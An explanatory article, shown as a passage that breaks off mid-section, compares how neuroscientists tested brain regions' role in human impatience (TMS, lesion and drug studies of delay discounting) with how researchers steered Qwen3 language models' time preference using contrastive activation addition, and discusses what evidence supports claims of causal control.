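# Validating activation steering of model preferences: lessons from experiments on human impatience

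## What impatience, brain stimulation and activation steering are

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while the model computes its answer. In two 2026 papers, researchers tried this on time preference, which is how much weight a chooser gives to when a reward arrives. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added a vector to Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The model then chose larger, later payments more often, and subtracting the vector shifted its choices towards immediate ones. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, reported a similar shift in a smaller Qwen3 model and called the evidence suggestive.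 When can we say that such a vector controls the model's patience?

Neuroscientists have worked on the human version of this question for about two decades. They have stimulated parts of the brain, studied people with damage to those parts and given volunteers drugs, then looked for changes in how people choose between money now and money later. Their tools are cruder than a steering vector, but neuroscientists make the same inference, from a change in choices to a claim about what produced it, and they have had longer to find out where that inference goes wrong.

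### Impatience as a number

An intertemporal choice is a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later, such as $20 now or $30 in a month. People generally lean towards the sooner one. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, describe this as delay discounting: a reward's subjective value falls as its delay grows. The discount rate, written k, says how steeply it falls, and a higher k means more impatience. Several formulas for the fall are in use. The one that Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging*, call the most established is hyperbolic:

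V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the chooser today.

A value of k means little to most readers by itself, but it converts easily into money. Take a smaller reward S, available now, and a larger reward L, available after D days. The immediate reward has a delay of zero, so its value is simply S. The later reward is worth L / (1 + kD). The chooser is indifferent when the two values are equal, that is, when S = L / (1 + kD), and rearranging gives

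L / S = 1 + kD

This ratio, called the indifference multiplier, is how many times larger the later reward must be for the chooser to have no preference between the two. The table gives it for two discount rates that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare, along with the later sum that would match $100 now.

| Discount rate k (per day) | Multiplier at 30 days | Multiplier at 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 (human controls) | 1.39 ($139) | 5.75 ($575) |
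| 0.005 (upper bound for language models) | 1.15 ($115) | 2.83 ($283) |

The human figure in the table comes from the comparison group in Kirby and colleagues' *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), which was made up of 60 people without a drug habit. They chose among delays of one week to six months, so the multiplier for a full year extends the formula beyond the delays they faced. The figure for models is an upper limit. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models the same kind of questionnaire and found rates between 0.0016 and 0.0041. At the lower of these, $158 in a year would match $100 now. The low rates also depend on the method. When the researchers instead raised or lowered the later reward until the model switched its choice, the median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, compared with 0.0025 from the questionnaire. That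 would make the model slightly less patient than the human controls.

Such disagreements are possible because, as Keidel and colleagues point out, nobody observes a discount rate directly. Researchers estimate it from choices. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* gives the example of an item from the standard 27-question test that offers $19 now or $25 in 53 days. A person who is indifferent between the two has a multiplier of 25/19, or about 1.32, and therefore a k of 0.32/53, or about 0.006. Someone who takes the $25 has a lower k, and someone who takes the $19 has a higher one. With enough such items, researchers can place a person's k between two values, provided that the answers are consistent with one another.

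Under exponential discounting, the main alternative, value falls by the same proportion every day. Under hyperbolic discounting, the proportion lost each day shrinks as the delay grows, which can reverse a choice. With k at 0.013, a chooser prefers $100 now to $125 in 30 days, because they would want $139 to wait. If both payments are pushed back by a year, the formula values them at about $17 and $20, so the same chooser prefers the larger one. Whether language models follow a hyperbolic curve is an open question, according to Rios-Sialer and colleagues. The indifference multiplier is therefore often safer to report for a model, because a researcher can estimate it separately at each delay without assuming any curve, whereas a single k is reliable only if the formula fits.

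### Ways of changing a brain

In functional magnetic resonance imaging studies of patience, volunteers make intertemporal choices, such as between $20 now and $30 in a month, while a scanner tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Several regions are reliably active during these choices, but this doesn't show that any of them produces the choice. A region that serves working memory will be active whether or not it influences the decision, because volunteers have to hold two amounts and a delay in mind. Other regions may respond to a decision already made elsewhere in the brain. Moro and colleagues treat imaging results as correlations, and find them contradictory even among similar experiments. To learn whether a region contributes to patience, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the choices change.

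Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) does this from outside the skull. The experimenter holds a coil against the head and sends brief pulses of current through it. Each pulse creates a magnetic field, which induces a current in the cortex underneath and can make neurons there fire. A series of pulses at one per second or slower generally lowers the tissue's excitability for a while afterwards, and a series at five per second or faster generally raises it. An experimenter can therefore lower a region's excitability, give the choice task, and compare the answers with those given after sham stimulation, which imitates the procedure without delivering an effective dose. Most of these studies target the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), at the upper side of the frontal lobe. Moro and colleagues suspect that convenience is a big part of the reason. The ventral striatum, a reward region,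 lies too deep for the magnetic field to reach, and stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes, hurts because it makes the facial muscles contract.

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is gentler. It passes a weak constant current, normally no more than 2 milliamperes, between two electrodes on the head. Kelley, Gallucci and colleagues (2019) explain in *Stimulating Self-Regulation* that this current shifts neurons' resting voltage rather than making them fire. Neurons under the positive electrode (the anode) then typically need less input to fire, and neurons under the negative one (the cathode) need more. For movement and sensation, it is fairly reliable that the anode improves what a region does and the cathode impairs it. This pattern is much less dependable for higher functions, which rely on large networks of excitatory and inhibitory connections,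 so stimulating one point can either improve or impair them. Even in the motor cortex, two studies that Kelley and colleagues cite found that anodal stimulation raised excitability in only 50 to 64% of participants. The current also spreads through the tissue between the electrodes, so "DLPFC stimulation" in a tDCS paper refers to where an electrode was placed, which is only a rough guide to where the current acted.

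Lesion studies use brain damage already caused by a stroke, tumour or injury. Researchers give the choice task to people with damage in one region and compare them with people who have damage elsewhere or none. If losing the tissue changes people's choices, the tissue or the fibres running through it probably played a part in them. The damage is drastic and certain to have occurred, whereas it can be unclear whether a weak current affected the brain at all. But lesions are not randomly assigned, and researchers seldom know how patient the person was beforehand. Moro and colleagues add that lesions are rarely confined to one region and that the brain reorganises after an injury in ways that vary between people.

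Drug studies change chemical signalling in the brain. A volunteer might take levodopa, from which the brain makes dopamine, or a compound that blocks dopamine receptors, and on another day a placebo that looks the same. Ideally, neither the volunteer nor the experimenter knows which is which. Rodent experiments described by Moro and colleagues give a reason to try this, because switching dopamine neurons in the midbrain on or off altered how long a mouse would wait for a reward. Unlike that targeted switching, a tablet affects every region that has the relevant receptors, so a drug study tests a signalling system but gives little evidence about which region matters. The drug may also change alertness, mood or response speed, any of which could affect the answers on a choice task.

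### How steering changes a language model

Researchers can measure every activation in a language model exactly, which brain scanners cannot do for neurons, but in both cases measuring activity does not show whether it causes a choice. In a comparison of methods for studying brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that examining the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to understand how a system computes. The counterpart of a brain imaging study is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict, for instance, whether an answer is short-term or long-term. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses when it chooses. In the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, probes were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but adding a vector changed the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22. Mráz and Shenk base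 causal claims only on the experiments in which they intervened, not on probes.

They intervened on the residual stream. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B. For each token, the model maintains a running vector. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction of the next token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the vector that layer passes to the next. Anything a researcher adds at layer 40 therefore becomes part of the input to layer 41 and all later layers.

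A steering vector is a direction in this space that a researcher adds to the residual stream to change behaviour. The common recipe for finding one is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It begins with a set of two-option questions. Suppose that one of them offers (A) $100 today or (B) $150 in a year. The researcher makes two copies, one ending in the answer "A" and the other in "B", runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at the answer letter. Subtracting one recording from the other gives a difference vector for that question, and the steering vector is the average over all n questions:

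v = (1/n) × Σ [ a(question, later answer) − a(question, sooner answer) ]

where a(…) stands for the activation at the chosen layer. The subtraction cancels whatever the two copies share, such as the topic and the wording of the question, and the averaging thins out the peculiarities of single questions.

The vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of answers, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. If the later reward were always option B, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters. Mráz and Shenk used natural sentences instead of lettered options. One of their prompts, about drawing up a roadmap, continues either with what a team can deliver in the next 30 days or with the position it wants in 10 years. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each continuation. They acknowledge that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract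 and less urgent than short-term ones, so their vector may contain some of those differences too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the name CAA for a slightly different procedure, in which the direction comes from a trained probe instead of a plain average.

To steer, the researcher picks a layer and changes its residual stream h while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. With the subtraction in the order above, a positive α should push the model towards later rewards, a negative α should push it towards sooner ones, and zero leaves it unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Mráz and Shenk add it at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generates. The size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α, so a strength of 2 in one paper may push the model harder than a strength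 of 50 in another. If v is the raw average difference, a strength of 1 adds that difference once. Mráz and Shenk first rescale v to length 1, so α equals the length of the added vector, and they use strengths up to 128.

Activation steering gives researchers more control than a TMS coil does. They know exactly which vector they added and where, can remove it without any after-effect, and can ask the same model the same question with and without it. They still have to establish what the vector did to the model's choices, and how.

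### Three claims about an intervention

Suppose a model picks the later payment in 55 out of 100 questions before steering and in 80 with steering. Someone could report that the vector changed the model's answers, that it changed the model's time preference, or that it reliably controls that preference. Writers and readers easily move from one of these claims to another, although each requires more evidence than the one before.

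The modest claim is that the intervention changes answers. Supporting it requires asking the same questions with and without the intervention and finding a difference larger than chance would produce. This is a causal claim, which a brain scan or a probe can't support, but it doesn't explain why the answers changed.

To say that the intervention changes a preference is to make a claim about that reason. "Preference" here means the pattern of trade-offs between amount and delay that a discount rate or an indifference multiplier summarises, so using the word for a language model doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Other things can change answers too. A vector that favoured the bigger number on the page, or whichever option came second, would also produce more choices of the later reward. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, a series of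 investments with no deadline, it chose the long-term one every time it was listed second but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Overall, it chose the long-term investment 62% of the time. An intervention that only weakened the model's tendency to pick the second option would change that figure, and the change could be mistaken for a change in patience. Human volunteers' answers can also change for reasons other than patience, for example if the pulses are unpleasant and they hurry through the questions to finish.

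If steering has really changed a model's preference by changing k, the multiplier 1 + kD should change a little at short delays and a lot at long ones, regardless of the order or wording of the options. At a delay of zero it should not change, because it equals 1 for every value of k. Impatience therefore can't explain why a steered model would choose $100 today over $150 today.

Reliable control is a stronger claim still. It means that somebody can choose a steering strength in advance and get roughly the intended change in preference, on questions that weren't used to build the vector, without harming the model's other behaviour. An intervention can shift a preference in one experiment without meeting this standard. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the model's open-ended text worse, so they limited the range they used. Mráz and Shenk's vector worked on questions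 about money, which had not been used to build it, and this counts in its favour. They also caution that they tested a single model with a small set of prompt templates, and that their strongest settings may have changed more than time preference.

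## How a brain region was shown to affect patience

The evidence that the left DLPFC affects human patience depends heavily on one TMS experiment, published in 2010. The researchers found that disrupting the region made people choose immediate money more often. They also gave the same people tasks that the stimulation should not affect if the researchers' explanation was right. Without those tasks, they could have claimed only that stimulation changes answers.

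### What the scans suggested

Two imaging studies set up the question. In 2004, McClure and colleagues scanned people while they made intertemporal choices. As Moro and colleagues summarise the result, the dopamine system of the midbrain and some connected regions became active for immediate rewards, whereas lateral prefrontal and parietal areas became active for every choice, whatever the delays. McClure and colleagues proposed two interacting systems and named them β and δ, after the terms of a formula that economists use for impatience:

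V = A for a reward available now

V = A × β × δ^D for a reward delayed by D days

Both β and δ are numbers below 1. Multiplying by β lowers the value of any delayed reward once, and δ lowers it further for each day of delay. This is called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic formula has no equivalent of β, the separate reduction for rewards that aren't immediate.

In 2007, Kable and Glimcher instead proposed that a single system values both immediate and delayed rewards. In their scans, activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the subjective value of a reward.

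Neither study could show what the lateral prefrontal cortex was doing. It might have been computing the value of delayed rewards, suppressing an impulse to take the immediate one, or only holding the numbers in memory. Disrupting the region should have different effects in each case.

### The stimulation experiment

In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (2010), Figner, Knoch and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) at one pulse per second to make the brain tissue underneath less excitable. Moro and colleagues list 18 people who received it over the left lateral prefrontal cortex and 19 who received it over the right. A third group had sham stimulation. Everyone then answered questions such as whether they would prefer $20 today or $30 in two weeks, an example quoted in Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*. People who had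 received left-sided stimulation chose the immediate sum more often than either of the other groups.

The volunteers also chose between two future rewards, such as $20 in two weeks or $30 in four weeks, and judged how attractive rewards were without choosing between them. Stimulation changed neither these choices nor these judgements. Each of these findings counts against a different explanation of the main result.

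| Comparison | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Left TMS against sham | More immediate choices after left TMS | People changed their answers because they expected stimulation to affect them |
| Left TMS against right TMS | More immediate choices after left TMS | The noise and discomfort of real pulses made people hurry |
| Choices between two delayed rewards | No change | People became careless, or could no longer compare sums and dates |
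| Ratings of attractiveness | No change | Money today looked better than before, or future money looked worse |

The choices between two delayed rewards are also evidence about what kind of impatience the stimulation produced. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, β multiplies both values when both rewards are delayed, so it cancels out. An intervention that lowers β will therefore change choices that involve an immediate reward but not choices between two delayed ones, which is the pattern Figner and colleagues found.

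A general rise in k should also have shifted the delayed choices, though by less. Suppose that a person's k doubles from 0.013 to 0.026. The sum in two weeks that matches $20 today rises from $23.64 to $27.28. If both payments are pushed back by two weeks, the matching sum rises from $23.08 to $25.34, about three-fifths as much. With fewer than 20 people in each stimulated group, the researchers could have missed a shift of that size. The lack of a detected shift in the delayed choices is good evidence against carelessness, which should have disturbed both kinds of choice, but weaker evidence that only immediate rewards were involved.

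### Self-control or valuation

Figner and colleagues concluded that the left lateral prefrontal cortex supports self-control. On their account, other parts of the brain value the two rewards, and the lateral prefrontal cortex then helps a person resist the immediate one. This account explains why the ratings stayed the same and why stimulation had no effect when neither reward was immediate.

The argument depends on ratings and choices drawing on the same valuation. If the brain instead works out values afresh when a person chooses, stimulation could alter them at that moment without changing a separate rating. Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014) argued for something like this in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC are associated with temporal discounting*. They scanned 27 people, who each made 216 choices between $25 that day and a delayed payment of $25 to $54 after 7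 to 200 days. The researchers paid out one randomly selected choice, so the answers had real consequences.

Hare and colleagues found that an area of the left DLPFC was more active when people chose to wait, even after controlling for how much each person valued the delayed offer. They controlled for value because some delayed offers, such as $35 in a week, take little self-control to accept. They then used dynamic causal modelling to study how the DLPFC interacted with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes whose activity tracks the value of many kinds of reward. This method fits competing models of how activity in one region drives activity in another and compares how well they explain the scans. In the best-fitting model, the DLPFC's influence on the vmPFC increased when people were choosing, and increased further when they chose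 to wait. The vmPFC's influence on the DLPFC did not increase significantly.

Hare and colleagues also used the model's estimated parameters to predict whether a person left out of the analysis was more or less patient than average. The predictions were 71% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, but the interval was wide, from 54% to 85%. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the connections between the two regions or replaced the left DLPFC with the matching area on the right. They concluded that the DLPFC promotes waiting by changing how the vmPFC values the options during the choice, rather than by intervening afterwards.

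This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it differs in kind from Figner's. Hare and colleagues inferred the direction of influence between the two regions by comparing models of scans, not by intervening on the connection. They also expected vmPFC activity to rise with the value of the delayed offer, but across the group it did not, because it rose in many people and fell in many others. They found the expected signal only after redefining value separately for the 15 people who mostly waited and the 12 who mostly took the money now, an adjustment they describe as post hoc. They disagree with Figner and colleagues less than it first appears. They accept that the DLPFC may matter for decisions and not for ratings made without a decision, and they dispute only the claim that it acts after valuation has finished.

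An earlier experiment, *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex decreases valuations during food choices* (2009), found that volunteers placed lower values on real foods after TMS than in a control condition. This makes it more credible that the DLPFC influences valuation. However, the experiment stimulated the right side, where Figner and colleagues found no effect on choices about money, and none of the foods involved a delay, so it doesn't show that left-sided stimulation changes patience by changing valuation.

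More recent work has moved away from explaining patience as resistance to an impulse. Kapetaniou and Soutschek, in *Beyond impulse control* (2025), point out that people who do well on laboratory tests of inhibition, such as the Stroop task, are not noticeably more patient, while people with better working memory are. They propose that the DLPFC maintains and updates the value of an abstract future reward. They cite experiments in which reminders of specific future events made people more patient. Such reminders should, if anything, reduce the need to suppress an impulse, yet they strengthened the signals for future rewards in the DLPFC and other regions associated with control.

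Hutcherson and Tusche offer another reading of the scans in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*. In models of evidence accumulation, a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence for each option until one option reaches a threshold. Activity in the DLPFC could reflect this process whichever option a person chooses. That would weaken the case for treating DLPFC activity as a sign of self-control, but it would not explain why disrupting the left DLPFC pushed people towards immediate money in particular.

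Fifteen years after the experiment, researchers still disagree about how the stimulation worked, but the causal finding doesn't depend on the answer. Evidence can show that an intervention affects choices without showing how, so evidence for the effect shouldn't be presented as evidence for a favoured mechanism.

### A second route to patience

Stimulating the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), like stimulating the DLPFC, has made people less patient. The TPJ is where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and researchers usually associate it with taking another person's point of view. In 2016, Soutschek and colleagues reported experiments in which they tried to disrupt the region with continuous theta-burst stimulation, a form of TMS that delivers rapid bursts of pulses. Moro and colleagues list two groups, of 22 and 20 people, who discounted delayed rewards more steeply after stimulation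 of the TPJ. Another 21 people, who were stimulated over an area that processes touch, showed no change.

The researchers linked the effect to perspective-taking. Innovations-report's announcement of the study, *Overcoming egocentricity increases self-control*, describes a second task in which people chose between a payoff only for themselves and a smaller one that also benefited somebody else. The idea is that waiting for money is like sharing it with another person, with one's future self as the other person. Someone who struggles to take their future self's point of view has less reason to wait, even if they have no trouble resisting temptation.

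*The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues, 2020) tested this more directly by combining stimulation with imaging. Sixty people chose between 10 Swiss francs today and 10 to 20 francs after 1 to 180 days, both before and after stimulation. Some received stimulation over the right TPJ and the rest over the vertex (the top of the head) as a control. In a separate task, they judged whether events such as their own wedding or the first landing on Mars lay in the past or the future. They answered sometimes from the present and sometimes as if eight years had passed.

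Stimulating the TPJ made people discount more steeply at long delays than stimulating the vertex did. The result is fairly fragile. It came from fitting a discount curve with two parameters. Stimulation did not change k, but it did change the second parameter, which mostly affects long delays (p = 0.04). That p-value is from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The researchers found no significant effect when they fitted the ordinary hyperbolic formula or the quasi-hyperbolic one. However, the two-parameter curve fitted the choices better than either alternative, and the researchers had reason to predict the direction from their 2016 experiments. They also checked two other explanations, and found that choices had not become more random and that people did not find TPJ stimulation more unpleasant than vertex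 stimulation.

The other task partly supported the proposed mechanism. After stimulation, the TPJ group was slower than the vertex group at judging future events relative to past ones. But this difference came largely from the vertex group improving with practice, and the TPJ group alone showed no significant change. People who slowed down more on future events also tended to become more impatient at long delays, though the correlation was weak (0.17).

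Brain imaging showed that communication between the TPJ and the striatum reflected the value of delayed rewards less closely after the TPJ had been disrupted. Soutschek and colleagues therefore describe a route to patience that works by picturing the future instead of controlling an impulse. The two routes may well overlap, since Kapetaniou and Soutschek report that the same stimulation also weakened signals for delayed rewards in the DLPFC. Stimulating either region produces more choices of the sooner reward, so an experimenter could not tell from the total number of such choices which process had changed. The type of question on which the change appears is more informative, because the effect of left DLPFC stimulation depended on an immediate reward being available, while the effect of TPJ stimulation was clearest at long delays.

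### Patients with frontal damage

If the DLPFC contributes to patience, people with damage to it might discount more steeply. Fellows and Farah tested this in *Dissociable elements of human foresight* (2005), five years before the TMS experiment. They asked people with damage in different brain areas, and healthy people of similar age, to make 27 hypothetical choices between money now and more money in 7 to 180 days. The last column of the table converts each group's average discount rate into the amount in 30 days that would be worth the same to them as $100 now.

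| Group | People | Average k | Matches $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial frontal damage | 12 | 0.017 | $151 |
| Dorsolateral frontal damage | 13 | 0.012 | $136 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 13 | 0.019 | $157 |
| No brain damage | 26 | 0.012 | $136 |

Neither frontal group discounted significantly more steeply than the patients with damage elsewhere. On average, people with dorsolateral damage discounted as steeply as healthy people. They also understood the task, since on average they gave only one inconsistent answer in 27.

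This is a problem for a simple account of the TMS result, but both findings can be right. The patients had lived with their injuries for between six months and ten years, so other tissue may have taken over some of the damaged areas' functions. TMS lowers excitability only briefly, which leaves the brain little chance to adapt. Only seven of the 13 patients had damage on the left, and Fellows and Farah say that their study was too small to detect differences between the sides. The damage also varied in location and may not have included the spot that Figner and colleagues stimulated. The lesion result counts against the claim that people cannot be patient without an intact DLPFC, but the TMS result supports the more modest claim that the left DLPFC normally contributes to patience.

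Studies of ventromedial damage contradict each other more directly. Fellows and Farah found normal discounting in people with this damage. In 2010, Sellitto and colleagues studied people with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region. They reported that these people discounted more steeply than both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. Their study offered hypothetical food and discount vouchers as well as money.

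Peters and D'Esposito (2016), in *Effects of Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice*, suggest a way to partly reconcile these findings. They compared nine people with medial orbitofrontal damage with 19 matched controls, and found that the size of the damage's effect depended on how much self-control the choice required. In some questions the sooner reward was immediate, and in others it came after 30 days. When they reanalysed the data in *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule in inter-temporal and risky choice* (2020), the patients' discount rate for immediate rewards was only numerically higher than the controls'. There was much stronger evidence that the patients' choices changed more than the controls' when the sooner reward was immediate rather than 30 days away.

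Because Fellows and Farah always offered the sooner reward immediately, they could not make that comparison within each person. They had to compare discount rates between small groups whose members varied widely, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The steepest discounter in their study was the ventromedial patient with the largest lesion, although lesion size did not otherwise predict k.

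Immediacy cannot be the whole explanation, because Sellitto and colleagues also offered immediate rewards and did find a difference. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking during intertemporal choice* reports the same result for 12 patients and 41 healthy people. Which tissue the patients had lost probably matters too. The later studies make it more likely than not that damage in this area increases discounting, but the groups are so small that a few unusual patients could change an average.

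In *Does ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage really increase impulsiveness?*, eight people with ventromedial damage discounted delayed rewards more steeply than controls but uncertain rewards less steeply, so calling these patients impulsive would go beyond the data. The effect of brain damage on patience also depends on where the damage is. Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2016) found in *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage in Humans* that people with damage to the insula, a region folded inside the brain's outer surface, were more patient than the comparison groups.

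### What agreement between methods adds

Peters and D'Esposito found that medial orbitofrontal damage disrupted people's ratings of rewards that they did not have to choose between, whereas TMS of the left lateral prefrontal cortex had changed choices but not ratings. Together, these results fit the idea that the medial region represents value and the lateral region influences how a person uses or adjusts it when choosing. Neither study could have supported this idea alone. The lesion study also shows that ratings can reveal a change in valuation, which the TMS result left in doubt. However, a permanent injury may have a much larger effect than a short session of TMS, so ratings might still be too crude to detect a smaller change.

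Agreement between scans, TMS and lesions is persuasive because the methods have different weaknesses, so a single artefact is unlikely to produce the same finding in all three. Hare and colleagues found activity linked to waiting in the left DLPFC without using stimulation, which makes it harder to attribute Figner's result to the physical sensation of stimulation.

The agreement about location is not fully independent, however, because Hare and colleagues searched for that activity only within 10 millimetres of the point that Figner and colleagues had stimulated. The result still counts as a successful test, since they could have found nothing there. Their failure to predict patience from the matching area on the right is better evidence that the side matters, although later stimulation studies disagree about the role of the right side. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude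 Effect on Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* connects the DLPFC to another influence on patience, the size of the sums on offer.

The same caution applies to language models. When a steering vector comes from a trained probe, as it did for Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the probe's accuracy and the vector's effect are not independent evidence. Both could reflect how abstract an answer is instead of its time horizon, in which case their agreement would not show that the vector represents time horizon.

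## How a language model's time preference has been steered

In the paper that introduced contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for "myopic reward", a form of impatience, from 950 two-option questions and tested it on 50 others. Adding the vector to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the short-sighted answer from 0.49 to 0.66, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.44.

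These figures show which way the model leaned, but not how much larger a later reward had to be before the model would wait for it. In 2026, Mráz and Shenk estimated a steered model's indifference multiplier, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues first looked for the layers on which time preference depends. Justin Shenk is an author of both papers, which address similar questions, so their findings are not fully independent.

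### Building a vector from short-term and long-term answers

Mráz and Shenk started with 500 questions that each have a short-term and a long-term answer. The answers mention time explicitly, like the 30 days and 10 years in the roadmap example. They used 400 questions to build the vector and kept the other 100 for testing. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activations on each question with each of its two answers. They supplied the answers instead of having the model generate them, a procedure known as teacher forcing.

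The researchers computed a separate steering vector at every fourth layer from 24 to 48 by taking the difference between the two means at that layer. Throughout, they switched off the mode in which Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The difference of means can also serve as a probe, and at its best layer it labelled 96% of the held-out answers correctly. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, reached 99%. Mráz and Shenk still steered with the difference of means, because the direction that sorts answers best isn't necessarily the one that changes choices most. They leave open whether the other directions would have steered better.

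They also tested the probes on 300 questions whose answers imply a time horizon without naming one. For instance, the first priority after a system failure could be to contain the damage or to redesign the architecture. The difference-of-means probe was right 77% of the time, so it detects more than words like "days" and "years", though it is considerably less accurate without them.

### New questions of the same kind

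In the first steering test, the model had to choose between two answers to each held-out question, shown in random order. The unsteered model chose the long-term answer 76.8% of the time. At layer 44, where steering had the largest effect, adding the vector at a strength of 128 raised this share to 93.1%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 33.7%. The difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 59.4 percentage points, compared with 36.5 points on the questions without time words. A random vector of the same length had much less effect.

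Before steering, the model gave long-term answers 76.8% of the time, so that share could rise by at most 23.2 points. The seemingly larger shift towards short-term answers therefore doesn't show that the model is easier to make impatient than patient.

Mráz and Shenk obtained these percentages with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. When they drew five random answers per question instead, the shares were 40.6%, 74.3% and 91.4%, so the effect does not depend on greedy decoding. However, the shares leave out answers that the scoring program couldn't classify, which made up 12.2% of the random answers at a strength of +128 and 6.6% without steering. If every unclassified answer at +128 had been short-term and every unclassified answer without steering had been long-term, the long-term share would still have risen, but only from about 76% to 80%.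 The shift towards the short term is too large for unclassified answers to explain.

### An indifference multiplier for a steered model

The second test is more informative because it uses sums of money, and the researchers built the vector without any such questions. In each prompt, a user asks whether to take one sum now or another after a delay. The test therefore measures the model's advice. Treating this advice as the model's own time preference assumes that it would make the same trade-off when choosing for itself.

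Mráz and Shenk used eight ratios of the later sum to the immediate one, from 1 to 100, and 12 delays, from an hour to ten years. They repeated each combination with eight payment sizes, so the amounts changed while the ratio stayed fixed. A choice between $100 and $150, for example, also appeared as $30 against $45 and as $800 against $1,200. Each steering setting therefore required 768 answers.

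To summarise the answers at one delay, the researchers calculated what they call an area-equivalent indifference multiplier. A simpler method would be to find the ratio at which the model switches from the immediate sum to the later one, but the model doesn't always switch cleanly. It might recommend waiting for 1.5 times the money and then recommend taking the money now when the ratio is 2. The area-equivalent measure averages over such reversals:

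log m* = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₈q₈

Here m* is the multiplier, and q is the share of answers at a given ratio that recommend taking the money now. Each ratio represents the part of a logarithmic scale closest to it, and w is the length of that part. The scale begins at a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero.

Suppose a model always recommends the money now at ratios up to 1.5 and always recommends waiting at ratios of 2 or more. The sum then covers the scale from 1 to the logarithmic midpoint between 1.5 and 2, which is √(1.5 × 2), so the multiplier is about 1.73. If the model instead recommended the money now in half of the questions at a ratio of 2, half of the part of the scale around 2 would also count, and the multiplier would rise to about 2.34.

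The table shows the results at layer 40, which Mráz and Shenk chose as an illustration. The multipliers are geometric means over the 12 delays.

| Steering strength at layer 40 | Indifference multiplier | Answers recommending the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Averaged this way, the later sum that matched $100 now was $267 without steering, $834 when the researchers subtracted the vector and $112 when they added it. These sums don't correspond to any particular delay, so they can't be converted into a discount rate.

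Steering changed the multiplier most at long delays, as expected if it altered how steeply value falls with time. At the median delay, the multiplier was 4.9 times as large under negative steering as under positive steering. At ten years, it was more than 56 times as large. The ten-year figure is a minimum because, at a strength of −128, the model recommended taking the money now in every classifiable answer, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. That was the largest ratio tested, so the researchers could say only that the multiplier was at least 100.

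The measure is also coarse at the top of the scale, where the tested ratios jump from 10 to 100. A model that switches anywhere between them gets a multiplier of about 31.6, whether it starts recommending waiting at 12 times the money or at 90. At the bottom, a model that always recommends waiting scores 1, so stronger steering could barely lower the measured average of 1.12. The results therefore establish the direction of the effect much better than its size at long delays.

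### Finding the layers that matter in a smaller model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a much smaller model with 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. Before steering it, they tried to find the layers that determine its choices. Their most direct method was activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another.

In one of the researchers' examples, the model chooses between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It chooses the $500,000, but switches to the $20,000 when the prompt includes an instruction to do as well as possible within eight months. The researchers ran both prompts and saved the activations. They then reran one prompt, replacing a single component's output with its saved output from the other prompt. If this moves the model towards the other choice, the component carries information that affects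 the decision.

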